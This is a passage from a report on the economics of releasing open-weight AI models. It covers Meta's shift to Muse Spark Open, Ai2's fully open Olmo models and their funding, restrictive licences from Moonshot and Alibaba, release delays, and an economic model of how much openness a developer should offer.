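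A bank might well pay IBM for all of that. But IBM's consultants could also install Qwen or Gemma and charge the same for support, so Granite pays for itself only if it brings IBM extra contracts or makes existing ones more profitable. The view of IBM's motives also comes from RedMonk, whose customers include IBM, Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

Thinking Machines' fine-tuning platform, Tinker, is a better complement for a laptop model than hosting. Adapting a model usually takes bigger hardware than running it, so a customer who runs the model on a laptop may still rent a server to adapt it. For Muse Glimmer, Hugging Face gives a practical minimum of eight data-centre chips with 80 GB of memory each to fine-tune all the weights. LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged, takes one such chip.

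Thinking Machines launched Inkling 2 Small on Tinker before publishing the weights, which fits this plan. The company still has to compete with free fine-tuning tools from Unsloth and Hugging Face, which anyone can use on rented chips. The French developer Mistral has a similar problem. It gives away some models and sells others, along with custom work for companies and governments. If those sales fall short, it has no advertising or chip business to support it.

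Some Chinese laboratories can publish models for years without a profitable complement, because investors or the state cover the losses. RedMonk says China helps subsidise Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai through vehicles such as the $8 billion National AI Industry Investment Fund, as part of a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The state may be satisfied if the models spread, but private investors will eventually want a profit. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a more restrictive licence than K2, and RedMonk suggests that uncertain economics may explain such retreats. American companies that sell tokens shouldn't count on these retreats, though, because a laboratory with state support can keep giving models away long after an ordinary business would have stopped.

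### Meta from Llama to Muse Spark Open

Meta has gone from open models to closed ones and back in less than four years, with advertising as its main source of income throughout. Its history is therefore useful for testing how much a company's other income explains its choice between open and closed models.

Meta launched its open-weight Llama models in February 2023 and released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. In *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* (2024), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the 405B model the first open-source model at the frontier. He argued that open models would spread the benefits of AI and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also pointed out that Meta's business did not depend on selling access to models, so giving Llama away did not undercut its revenue.

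A year later Zuckerberg was more guarded, saying Meta would be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). Llama 4 had disappointed developers, and Meta never released the weights of Behemoth, the largest model in that family. In April 2026 its new research group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, launched Muse Spark with closed weights. Meta then began selling access to the model, with a cheaper tier for customers who let Meta train on their prompts and the model's answers. On August 5 it launched Muse Spark 1.2 and a coding agent, Muse Code, again without releasing the weights.

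Five days later Meta published Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 and promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Glimmer's weights were on Hugging Face that day, August 10, according to Meta's announcement, which IT-Online reproduces. Hugging Face and Nvidia (2026) give the same release date. RedMonk describes the weights as "coming soon" at the announcement, but it may have confused them with the versions prepared for particular programs, some of which were due in the following days.

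In a 6,500-word essay published the same day, Zuckerberg argues that no single superintelligence can serve everyone's interests, because people want different things, and that safety therefore depends on a balance of power. In his example, courts become unfair if only one person has a superintelligent lawyer but fairer if everyone has one. PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, points out that this omits the case where everyone has some access but a few people can afford far more computing power. Meta's plan to auction extra computing power makes that case plausible.

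PPC Land also counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising", although advertising brought Meta $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

Meta kept its promise on October 15, a little over nine weeks after making it. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion per token. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this was version 1.2. The licence is narrower than Glimmer's and has "limited commercial terms", though Meta says many developers can use the model for free. Meta was already offering Muse Spark 1.3 to paying developers in September, so the model it gave away was one version behind the one it was selling.

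Advertising explains how Meta could afford to publish Glimmer. If the model cost $30 million, like the imaginary one above, Meta's advertising would have paid for it in a little over an hour. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* argues that Meta can put pressure on rivals that sell models because it doesn't need that revenue itself.

But Meta had the same advertising business in April 2026, when it kept Muse Spark closed, so advertising can't explain why it changed its mind. It is also unclear whether a free laptop model sells any more advertisements. Patience observes that people aren't using WhatsApp while they download a 30B model from Hugging Face, and Meta's own assistant still runs in Meta's data centres. In the formula, extra advertising sales could be close to zero.

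Patience suggests a better candidate for the complement, a personal agent that Meta hopes to offer. Such an agent would need to read files, calendars and the screen, and to keep working in the background. Apple and Google give their own software these privileges on phones but withhold them from other companies' apps. PCs are less restrictive, and a model that runs on them might give Meta a foothold. Meta also doesn't have to pay to serve the tokens that customers' own machines generate.

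A company with this plan loses data about how people use its model when it publishes the weights. When people use Meta's API, Meta can learn where the agent fails and, with their permission, train on what they typed. It can do neither when someone runs a copy of Glimmer on a laptop. Patience describes this interaction data as the valuable thing Meta gives up.

The timing may have had as much to do with Washington. In late July the White House floated a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded by posting a letter against restrictions on open models, which 235 companies had signed by the end of that week, by RedMonk's count. In his August essay, Zuckerberg asks the government to leave foreign open models alone, loosen the restrictions on training data and protect distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can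 observe". Such requests for better rules are more convincing from an American company that publishes open models itself.

According to Patience, Meta has a direct commercial interest in the passage on distillation because it distilled Glimmer from Muse Spark. That example is weaker than it looks, since Meta owns Muse Spark and doesn't need permission to distill it. Looser rules would help Meta more if it wanted to distill other companies' models.

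The cost side of the formula explains the difference between the two releases fairly well. Patience thinks Meta gave up almost no revenue by publishing a 30B model, because it was unlikely to win much API business at that size against Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. With Muse Spark, the model it sells, Meta waited, chose an older version and limited commercial use. In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that Meta doesn't sell access to models. That is no longer true, and Meta now behaves a little more like the companies that do.

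### Developer habits, hiring and other people's improvements

Companies that publish weights often mention benefits that don't appear as sales. These benefits can be real, but they are hard to measure, so a company that has already decided to publish can easily exaggerate them.

One benefit is that developers get used to a company's models and keep building on them. Nolan (2026) says in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that Llama gave Meta influence over the wider AI world even while rivals earned more by selling access to their models. That influence didn't last. According to Patience, work around Llama stalled after Llama 4, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu took a large share of downloads on Hugging Face. Developers can replace one free model with another fairly easily, so a company has to keep releasing good ones to hold their attention, and if it stops for a year it may have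 to win them back.

Influence over software tools may last longer. Meta created PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for building AI models, and later handed it to an independent foundation. The instructions for Muse Spark Open direct developers to PyTorch's tools for fine-tuning. If outsiders learn and improve the software that Meta's engineers use, Meta can adopt their improvements and hire people who already know it. A critic in Fortune (2026) goes further, saying that only Meta benefits if everyone uses systems that Meta designed, even open ones. That claim is too strong for Glimmer, because anyone can change it, rename it and build a competing product on it.

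Outside developers also improve the models themselves. Hugging Face had Glimmer working in several popular programs on the day of its release, and Unsloth was preparing its own compressed versions. This saved Meta some work, but a faster way to run Glimmer on a Mac mainly benefits Mac owners. Meta would gain more from an improvement it could use in its own data centres. It expects to spend at least $130 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, so an outside idea that let it do the same work with 1% less equipment could save more than $1 billion. Releasing Muse Spark is more likely to produce such an idea than releasing Glimmer, because Meta runs Muse Spark at scale.

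Recruitment is perhaps the weakest of these arguments in Meta's case. Many researchers like to work where they can publish, and an open model is good publicity among them. But Meta spent heavily to staff its Superintelligence Labs, and their first model was closed. Openness may make hiring easier or cheaper, but Meta evidently hired these people without promising much of it.

### When the income is too small or goes to someone else

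A company can create demand by giving away a model and still lose money, because other companies meet that demand. LLM Reference's *Muse Glimmer* lists hosted access to Meta's Glimmer model at $0.30 per million tokens read and $1.10 per million written. For the usual request of 10,000 tokens in and 2,000 out, that averages $0.43 per million, more than twice the hosted price of Gemma 4 31B. The model's Apache 2.0 license doesn't require hosts to pay Meta any of that money. Hugging Face also rents servers by the hour with Glimmer already installed.

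The launch of Muse Spark Open helped an even longer list of companies. Meta named seven services that would sell access to the model, and it made the weights available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. It also advertised that the model could run on two Apple Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each. Those computers are expensive, and Meta can't charge for them. The licence's restrictions may help Meta recover some of the other income.

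Companies that build applications can also benefit from a model that another company gives away, as Cursor did with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Giving models away is harder for a start-up like Moonshot than for Nvidia or Meta, because Moonshot has no large business that gains when its models become popular.

A new free model can also fail because people already have something just as good. Hugging Face lists 22 capability tests comparing Glimmer with Qwen3.6-27B, an older free model from Alibaba. Glimmer scored higher on 12 and lower on 10. It was much better at using some kinds of tools and clearly worse at operating a computer through its screen. Alibaba then released Qwen3.8-27B in the same month, and its reported score on SWE-bench Pro was about ten points above Glimmer's 51.2%, though the two sets of tasks were not identical. If Glimmer had never appeared, most of its users could have downloaded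 a Qwen model and bought the same hardware. Meta therefore probably created much less extra demand, whether for its own products or other companies', than the number of downloads suggests.

Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business AWS, doubts that giving models away makes sense. RedMonk quotes him telling analysts in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." He also noted that open models are expensive to develop and often have no obvious income to sustain them. Garman's employer has a financial interest in both closed and free models. Amazon sells access to closed models and has invested in Anthropic, but AWS also rents out servers for other companies' free models, which it pays nothing to train.

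One reply, from Patience, is that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have already spent billions on their training runs, so each should consider only what it would lose by publishing now. A company can lose very little by publishing a small model distilled from a large one, because it may never have expected to earn much from selling the small model.

This reply works for a model that already exists, but someone still has to pay for the next one. Glimmer was cheap partly because it was trained using Muse Spark, which was expensive. In the second quarter of 2026, after $31.08 billion of capital spending, Meta had $784 million in free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investments. That was 91% less than a year earlier. If Meta had to save money, free models would be easy to cut because it would lose no revenue. Garman's objection is therefore stronger against a company that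 trains a large model just to give it away than against one that publishes a small by-product of a model it needed anyway.

Brookings, the Washington think tank, argues that American leadership in AI depends on a thriving group of companies that provide open weights. Even if that is right, most of the benefit goes to the country as a whole. That could justify government spending on open models, but it gives a company's shareholders little reason to fund them.

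## How non-profit and publicly funded developers decide what to release

A developer funded by grants doesn't depend on selling access to its models, so a free release doesn't undercut its income and it can usually publish everything it has. It still has to decide what to train and how much work to put into releasing the parts that aren't needed to run the model. Both decisions depend on what the developer and its funders want the model for.

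Someone testing a claim about how models learn needs the training text and code, plus copies of the model saved at different points in training. Students need the same things, but less of each. A government that wants a model to speak its languages may need only good weights, whoever made the original model. If it also wants independence from foreign or private suppliers, it needs weights it can keep, plus the training recipe if it hopes to build the next version itself.

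### What Ai2 publishes besides the weights

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded Ai2 in 2014. Its main language models are called Olmo, and the largest recent ones have 32 billion parameters, about the most a good laptop can hold. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ai2 published the weights and training text from each stage, the programs for cleaning the text and for training and testing the model, and the training logs. Ai2 also published the 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text from which it chose the 6 trillion in its main training mix, so another team can choose differently. It released samples of 150 billion and 10 billion tokens for people with less computing power.

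Ai2 goes further with Olmicro, its family of much smaller models, by including the full training state with every checkpoint on Hugging Face. The training state consists of the weights and the running figures that the training program uses to decide how far to adjust each one. A researcher can go back to a chosen checkpoint, change the data and continue training from there.

Outside researchers have used these parts for studies that weights alone wouldn't allow. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes a study in which Arb Research and several universities searched Olmo 3's training data and compared its checkpoints. They showed that reworded copies of test questions in the training text can make a model look more capable than it is. They couldn't have found those copies from the final weights alone. Yuan He, then at Oxford, used Olmo to study why models treat equivalent statements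 of a fact differently, and traced this to how often names appear in the training text.

Ai2 says a fully open model was essential in every case it lists, which may be a slight overstatement. One group studied demographic bias in medical uses. Researchers can measure such bias with the weights alone, but they need the training data to trace it to particular text.

Research on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, has a similar problem because most of it starts from open-weight models whose training text is secret. According to Ettinger and colleagues, if that text contained the test questions, false rewards can work as well as true ones. Researchers may then credit a new method with an improvement that came from the earlier training data. Ai2 published a base model for these experiments, along with practice problems it had filtered to remove overlaps with the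 earlier training text.

### Why these developers build small models

Training costs are the obvious reason. Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips, including testing. At the $2 per chip-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume:

56 days × 24 hours × 1,024 chips × $2 = $2.75 million

The table compares this with other models, using the same $2 for H100 and H200 chips and an assumed $5 for the newer B300. The figures for Singapore's SEA-LION models and for OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model are from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments.

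| Model | Chip-hours | Approximate cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmicro 275M | 192 (B300) | $1,000 | Ai2 |
| Gemma-SEA-LION 9B | 1,350 (H100) | $2,700 | *Buy versus Build an LLM* |
| Olmicro 2.7B | 21,500 (B300) | $108,000 | Ai2 |
| Llama-SEA-LION 70B | 76,160 (H100 and H200) | $152,000 | *Buy versus Build an LLM* |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 1.38 million (H100) | $2.75 million | Ettinger and colleagues |
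| gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 million (H100) | $4.2 million | *Buy versus Build an LLM* |

These figures leave out salaries and most of the failed experiments. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that, in some cases, 82% of a training effort goes to exploratory work. If that held for Olmo 3, the $2.75 million would be the remaining 18% and the whole effort would have cost about $15 million. The large share spent on exploratory work is also Ai2's best economic argument for publishing it, since other laboratories can skip experiments that Ai2 has already paid for.

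Scientists also have to repeat experiments. Suppose a researcher wants to compare three selections of training text, and trains a model on each one three times to check that any difference isn't due to chance. With the smallest Olmicro model, the nine runs take about nine days on one eight-chip machine. With Olmo 3 32B, they would take almost a year and a half on Ai2's 1,024 chips and cost about $25 million.

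Small models are useful for this only if their results carry over to larger ones. Ai2 fitted a trend line to the test scores of the four smaller Olmicro models, and it predicted the 2.7B model's score to within 0.3 points. That is encouraging, but 2.7B is still small, and we can't infer from it how well the line would predict the score of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

Many researchers who use these models also have modest hardware. Reinforcement learning on an Olmicro model of 1.4B or less takes under seven hours on one server, according to Local Model Watch. The same method raised the 2.7B model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 37.4% to 77.3%.

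Pythia shows how useful a weak model can be to science. EleutherAI, a small non-profit that grew out of an online group of volunteers, released this family of models in 2023, along with checkpoints from throughout training. Ai2 says it became one of the most widely used families of its kind, and that researchers used it to study how models memorise text and pick up new abilities. Yet the largest Pythia model does no better than guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and handles only 2,048 tokens at a time. Olmicro is Ai2's attempt to replace it, because findings about a 2023 design may not hold for current ones.

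### Public money in Switzerland and Singapore

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with Switzerland's national supercomputing centre and released it in 2025 in 8B and 70B versions. The developers trained it from scratch on text in more than a thousand languages and left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training. Outsiders can check that those sites were excluded only if the developers publish the data or the means to reconstruct it, so the developers had legal and political reasons for openness as well as scientific ones.

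Singapore's developers made Gemma-SEA-LION 9B by training Google's Gemma on about 200 billion more tokens. This took a week on eight chips and cost about a thousandth as much as Olmo 3 32B. For a government that mainly wants a model that handles Indonesian or Thai better, this looks like much better value. But the developers can't publish Google's training data and, like the makers of Uganda's Sunflower, they need a company to keep publishing models they can build on.

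Public projects can also build on each other's work. Danish Foundation Models is basing its own design on Ai2's FlexOlmo, which combines separately trained parts. Ai2 says the aim is to pool national expertise without pooling sensitive data. Nextcloud, whose collaboration software Germany's federal government uses, chose Olmo 3 for customers who want to run AI on their own machines, according to Ai2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud*. This suggests some demand for a model whose origins a customer can inspect, though it doesn't mean the German government uses Olmo.

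### How good the models are

Ai2's strongest general language model still appears to be Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from late 2025. Ettinger and colleagues tested it against the models in this table, where higher scores are better.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 78.1 | 70.9 | 22.9 | 0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 83.3 | 90.2 | 39.0 | 9.7 |
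| IFBench (following instructions) | 68.1 | 37.3 | 31.3 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.4 | 88.8 | 74.6 | 70.2 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 57.5 | 67.3 | 45.0 | 27.9 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 30.9 | 30.7 | 30.2 | 33.6 |

Olmo scored higher than Alibaba's Qwen 3 on seven of the 16 tests and lower on nine, after training on about a sixth as many tokens. It beat Google's Gemma 3 on every test, but that comparison favors Olmo because Olmo Think works through a problem at length before answering and Gemma 3 does not. Apertus is at the same disadvantage as Gemma 3. The tests are also mostly in English, so they measure little of Apertus's language coverage, which Swiss taxpayers funded.

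Both commercial models in the table are now old, and a user choosing a laptop model in December 2026 would probably do better with Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma 4. Nathan Lambert, who worked on turning Olmo's base models into assistants, writes in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that Olmo was obviously far from the best models, even at its own size. He adds that published recipes for that kind of training are falling further behind.

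Olmicro does well for its size. The 2.7B version averages 56.5 on Ai2's set of tests, against 56.7 for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B, which trained on more than twice as many tokens. A version that Ai2 trained on worked solutions scored 35% on the 2026 AIME competition problems, against 38.9% for Qwen3.5 4B, a larger commercial model. According to Local Model Watch, the original Olmicro models trail some rivals that concentrated on maths and code. They are base models, which continue a text but haven't yet been trained to act as assistants, so they don't suit most people looking for a chatbot.

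### Who pays, and what happens when they change their minds

Ai2's largest announced grant for open models is $152 million over five years, with $75 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and $77 million from Nvidia. That is about $30 million a year, while Meta expects to spend more than 4,000 times as much on capital projects in 2026. NSF's stated reasons include helping American scientists and making sure the leading open models are American. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, because everyone who repeats an Olmo experiment needs chips. The cluster that Ai2 brought into use in May 2026 runs on Nvidia's B300s.

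Ai2 has relied on other organizations for computing hardware, storage and some of its training data. *OLMo* (2024) reports that LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland, and the company MosaicML provided the hardware for training the first model. In August 2026, Hugging Face roughly tripled Ai2's storage for its published files to nearly two petabytes, according to Ai2 (2026). Qwen models from Alibaba, a commercial developer, wrote some of the examples used to teach Olmo 3 to reason.

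Ai2's most important funder is the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under Paul Allen's instructions. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire that the foundation was ending its general annual funding and would ask Ai2 to propose individual projects (*Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*). They expected it to favor practical uses of AI over open foundation models. A spokesperson said Ai2's mission was unchanged and the foundation was still developing its strategy.

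Ali Farhadi, Ai2's chief executive, announced his departure on March 12, 2026. Bill Hilf, the board chair, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models and that it's "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit." Later that month, Microsoft hired Farhadi and three colleagues, including Hanna Hajishirzi, who had helped lead Olmo. Lambert has also left, and says he never got another big project of his kind started after Olmo 3.

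Since then, Iz Beltagy, a member of the original team, has returned to lead research on Olmo, and Ai2 has kept publishing. In May, interim chief executive Peter Clark said in Ai2 (2026) that open models "remain fundamental to what we do", though he also described plans for scientific research tools, robotics and the environment. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in November Google gave Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to adapt a weather model for climate projections, the kind of applied work the foundation reportedly prefers. Ai2 had full funding for its 2026 programmes before Farhadi left, so any effect of the foundation's change on Olmo would probably show up in 2027 or later.

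In *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*, machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel argues that companies may stop giving good models away as training costs rise, and he hopes for much more public investment in local models. Ai2's year suggests that such funding would have to be steady. Its five-year grant pays for chips, but Hajishirzi, one of the grant's lead researchers, still left for Microsoft.

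### Checking whether a stranger could rebuild a model

The word "open" on a download page is little help here, so a reader has to look for the parts themselves:

| Published part | What is impossible without it |
|---|---|
| Final weights | Running the model independently |
| Base weights, from before assistant training | Repeating the assistant training from the same start |
| Checkpoints, with the training state | Seeing when an ability appeared, or resuming from that point |
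| The exact training text for every stage | Retraining the model, or searching for copied test questions |
| Data-cleaning code and the unfiltered text | Checking what the developer threw out |
| Training code, settings and logs | Repeating the run and spotting where it goes wrong |
| Test code and prompts | Reproducing the published scores |

Olmo 3 has nearly all of these. Its main gap is in the data cleaning row, because the 9 trillion tokens in its published pool had already gone through some cleaning. Qwen 3 32B fails at the second row because Alibaba published the finished model but no base version.

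Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) recommends a similar standard, the top "Open Science" class of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework. According to the institute, a developer can meet this standard by providing a thorough, auditable account of the training data instead of the data itself. Such an account may be enough for an audit, but outsiders can't train a model on it.

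Even someone with every part would be unlikely to get exactly the same weights, because small differences in how chips round numbers add up over a long training run. But the resulting model should be about as good. Ai2 trained its first OLMo model twice, once on AMD chips at LUMI and once on Nvidia chips at MosaicML, and the two versions performed almost identically after 2 trillion tokens. Anyone without a thousand chips can start with the 275M Olmicro, which costs roughly $1,000 to train.

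## Choosing the size, licence and timing of a release

Ai2 publishes nearly everything it has, but a company that also sells tokens usually wants to hold something back. It can publish a small model and keep the large one private, restrict what big companies may do with the weights, delay the release by a few weeks, or leave features out of the download. Alibaba used most of these methods in the summer of 2026. Its model team, Qwen, released the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter model under a restrictive licence on August 12, and those of Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0 two days later.

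### Publishing the small model and selling the large one

Of the 96 models that RedMonk tracks, 51% are open in some fashion. Chinese open-weight models usually have 70 billion parameters or more, while American ones such as gpt-oss, Glimmer, Gemma and Granite tend to be smaller and easier to run on local hardware. There are exceptions on both sides. In the autumn, American companies added two large models, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion parameters and is too large for any laptop.

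RedMonk attributes the pattern to what models cost to develop and what they are for. Moonshot built the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 to compete with the best closed models, while IBM built Granite to run on clients' premises. A company that already sells a strong large model has another reason to publish only a small one, since it can then keep charging for the large one.

A free small model limits the price of a paid large one to the difference in what they are worth to the customer. Suppose a customer values the large model's work at $100 a month and the small model's at $30. The customer will pay up to $70 for the large one. If the small model improves until it is worth $60, the most the seller can charge is $40. A rival's free model has the same effect.

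The difference depends on the work. These are Alibaba's own scores for the free 27B model and for Qwen3.8-Max, the paid service based on the 2.4-trillion-parameter model:

| Test | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| QwenSWEBench (Alibaba's in-house software engineering test) | 79.0 | 80.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro (real software problems) | 61.7 | 67.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 30.8 | 43.6 |
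| DeepSWE 1.1 (coding) | 42.2 | 56.6 |
| JobBench (professional tasks) | 33.4 | 53.4 |

The paid model has almost no advantage on the first test, though it has about 89 times as many parameters. Customers whose work resembles the tasks in JobBench have a much better reason to pay for it.

For most of the past year Alibaba chose which models to publish by size alone. According to noze's *Qwen3.8-Max*, it kept every Max model closed from September 2025 to July 2026, while the models it published from the Qwen3.6 series onwards fit on a single chip. When it did publish a Max-class model, it left out features of the paid version. Qwen describes the download as text-only, with no way to turn off the model's long reasoning before each answer. The paid version accepts images, can answer without that reasoning, reads up to a million tokens by default and has built-in tools. The 27B download handles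 images and video, probably because Alibaba had less revenue to protect there.

### Licences aimed at hosts and large companies

Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change, host and sell a model. The more restrictive licences of the past year are aimed at companies that could make a lot of money from the weights, and they don't affect most individuals.

Moonshot's licence terms have become tighter. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, compares the old and new versions. The July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required only that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the name "Kimi K2". The K3 licence keeps that clause and adds another for companies that sell access to language models. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

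Under the licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, a company sells "Model as a Service" if it gives outsiders meaningful control over the model's inputs, parameters or training data. A product that only embeds the model in particular features doesn't count, and neither does a service that relays requests to another host. Internal use is free for a company of any size.

Alibaba's licence for the 2.4-trillion-parameter model has the same structure but sets the revenue threshold at $50 million a year. It also covers some applications, which *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes as coding assistants and eWeek describes as AI work assistants. A coding tool like Cursor could therefore build on K3 by displaying its name, but might need Alibaba's permission to build on the large Qwen model. Alibaba sells a coding tool, Qoder, and a work assistant, QwenWork, so it has a reason to set stricter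 terms for companies that compete with them.

Mistral's licence for Devstral 2, a 123-billion-parameter coding model, gives no rights to a company with more than $20 million in monthly revenue (Willison, 2025, *Devstral 2*).

| Licence | Large company using the model internally | Large company hosting it for others | Very popular application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 (Qwen3.8-27B) | free | free | free |
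| Kimi K2 | free | must display the name | must display the name |
| Kimi K3 | free | needs an agreement | must display the name |
| Qwen3.8-Max | free | needs a licence | must display the name; some assistants need a licence |
| Devstral 2 | not allowed | not allowed | not allowed |

Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls Moonshot's $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot needs those companies because it had so little computing power that it paused new sign-ups during the rush for K3, and because some customers won't send data to a Chinese company. Agreements with other hosts let Moonshot take a share of what they earn from customers it couldn't have served. However, a signed contract gives the US government a clearer transaction to block than a download does.

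Such a clause would earn very little on a model small enough to run on a laptop. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written for K3, which averages $5 per million if five tokens are read for each one written. If a host paid 20% of that, Moonshot would get $10 million on 10 trillion tokens. The same share of Gemma 4 31B's average price of $0.16 per million would bring Google $320,000 on the same number of tokens. A developer of a 30B model would be giving up the goodwill that comes with a standard licence for an amount that might not cover its legal fees.

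A restrictive licence may also be hard to enforce. RedMonk notes that the law hasn't settled whether copyright covers weights, and standard open-source licences depend on copyright. Moonshot can at least rely on its contracts with hosts. A developer would have little to rely on against someone who broke the licence while running a model on a laptop, and no practical way of detecting the breach.

### How long to wait

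Chinese developers usually release a model's weights 10 to 14 days after announcing or launching it, according to RedMonk. American developers often take a hundred days or more, if they release the weights at all. RedMonk thinks the delays once came mostly from safety reviews and now more often have commercial motives.

| Model | First available or announced | Weights | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | July 27 | 11 days |
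| Qwen3.8-Max | July 19 (preview) | August 12 | 24 days |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 5 | October 15 | 71 days |
| Muse Glimmer | August 10 | August 10 | none |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 14 (weights only) | August 14 | none |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | planned for the following week | about a week |

These cases fit RedMonk's figures only loosely, and the two laptop models don't fit at all because neither came with a delay. Alibaba even reversed the usual order by publishing the 27B weights before its hosted version was ready.

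Developers rarely delay small models because waiting saves them little, as a rough estimate shows. Suppose a company makes $10 million a month in profit from a large hosted model and would lose 40% of that to other hosts after publishing it. Each month of waiting saves the company $4 million. For a small model that makes $200,000 a month, the saving is only $80,000, and the developer misses the period when people are most curious about the model. Even for the large model, the saving ends once a rival publishes an equally good one. In the data that Nagle and Yue collected in 2025, open models usually caught up with a new closed model in about 13 weeks.

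Thinking Machines offered Inkling 2 Small on Tinker, its hosted fine-tuning service, while it prepared to publish the weights under Apache 2.0. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes hosted fine-tuning as a stage between an ordinary API and a download. Customers can adapt the model with their own data, while the company can monitor their use and cut off their access. The company argues for this stage on safety grounds, but it also meant that anyone who wanted to adapt the model in its first week had to use Tinker. Customers could download their adapted versions once the weights came out, so they risked little by starting early.

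### Supporting material that also helps rivals

A developer can publish weights with almost no supporting material, or with code, instructions, test programs and fine-tuning recipes. Qwen's repository has instructions for running its models in several popular programs and recommendations for fine-tuning tools. Qwen's paid API accepts requests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, so customers can switch to or from Qwen without rewriting much software.

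*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) presents a mathematical model of this problem. It includes an established developer, a rival developer, a deployer that builds an application, and the application's users. The rival's AI model arrives only in the second of two periods.

The established developer moves first, setting a high or low fee for each unit of use and a level of openness, η. Openness covers everything that makes the model easier to adapt, from documentation to downloadable weights.

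The deployer then decides how much work to put into adapting the model. More work makes a better application, and people use the application in proportion to its quality, Q. The deployer's profit in the first period is:

(θ − w) × Q₁ − c × Q₁² ÷ (1 + η)

Here θ is what the deployer earns per unit of use, w is the fee, and c sets how expensive adaptation is. The squared term makes each further improvement cost more than the last. The deployer does best by choosing:

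Q₁ = (1 + η) × (θ − w) ÷ 2c

A lower fee or more openness therefore leads to a better application and more use.

By running the application, the deployer's engineers also learn where the developer's model fails, and they build tests and prompts around its behaviour. This learning divides the cost of adapting the same developer's next model by 1 + kQ₁, where k is the strength of the learning. In the basic version of the theory, none of it carries over to another developer's model.

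When the rival arrives, it charges the low fee. It also benefits from what the first developer published, because the deployer can reuse some of the public code and tools with the rival's model. That cuts the cost of switching by a factor of 1 + η. The established developer matches the rival's fee and both make their new models fully open, so only the two cost savings differ. The deployer stays if:

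kQ₁ ≥ η

More openness increases first-period use but also makes it easier for users to leave. A lower first-period fee also increases use, but without making it easier to leave.

### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

Xu and colleagues show that the established developer has three strategies worth considering. In Harvest, it charges the high fee, opens the model fully and lets the deployer leave. In Defend, it charges the high fee but limits openness just enough to keep the deployer. In Dominate, it charges the low fee, so the deployer uses the model heavily and gains enough experience with it to stay, even though the model is fairly open.

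One of the paper's illustrations uses θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.5 or 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5. With Harvest, quality in the first period is 2.5 × 2.5 ÷ 2 = 3.125, and the developer collects 2.5 × 3.125 = 7.81 in fees. It collects nothing in the second period. The following table works out the best strategy at three strengths of learning:

| k | Best strategy | First fee | Openness | Quality, period 1 | Quality, period 2 | Developer's total fees |
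|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13 | 14.06 (rival's model) | 7.81 |
| 0.21 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.36 | 1.69 | 7.63 | 8.05 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.42 | 13.55 | 9.49 |

At k = 0.21, the experience from Harvest would be worth 0.21 × 3.125 = 0.66, well below the 1.5 needed to keep the deployer. To keep it, the developer has to cut openness to 0.36. The developer then earns only 4.24 in the first period but another 3.81 in the second. That is slightly more in total than Harvest would bring, but users get a worse application in both periods.

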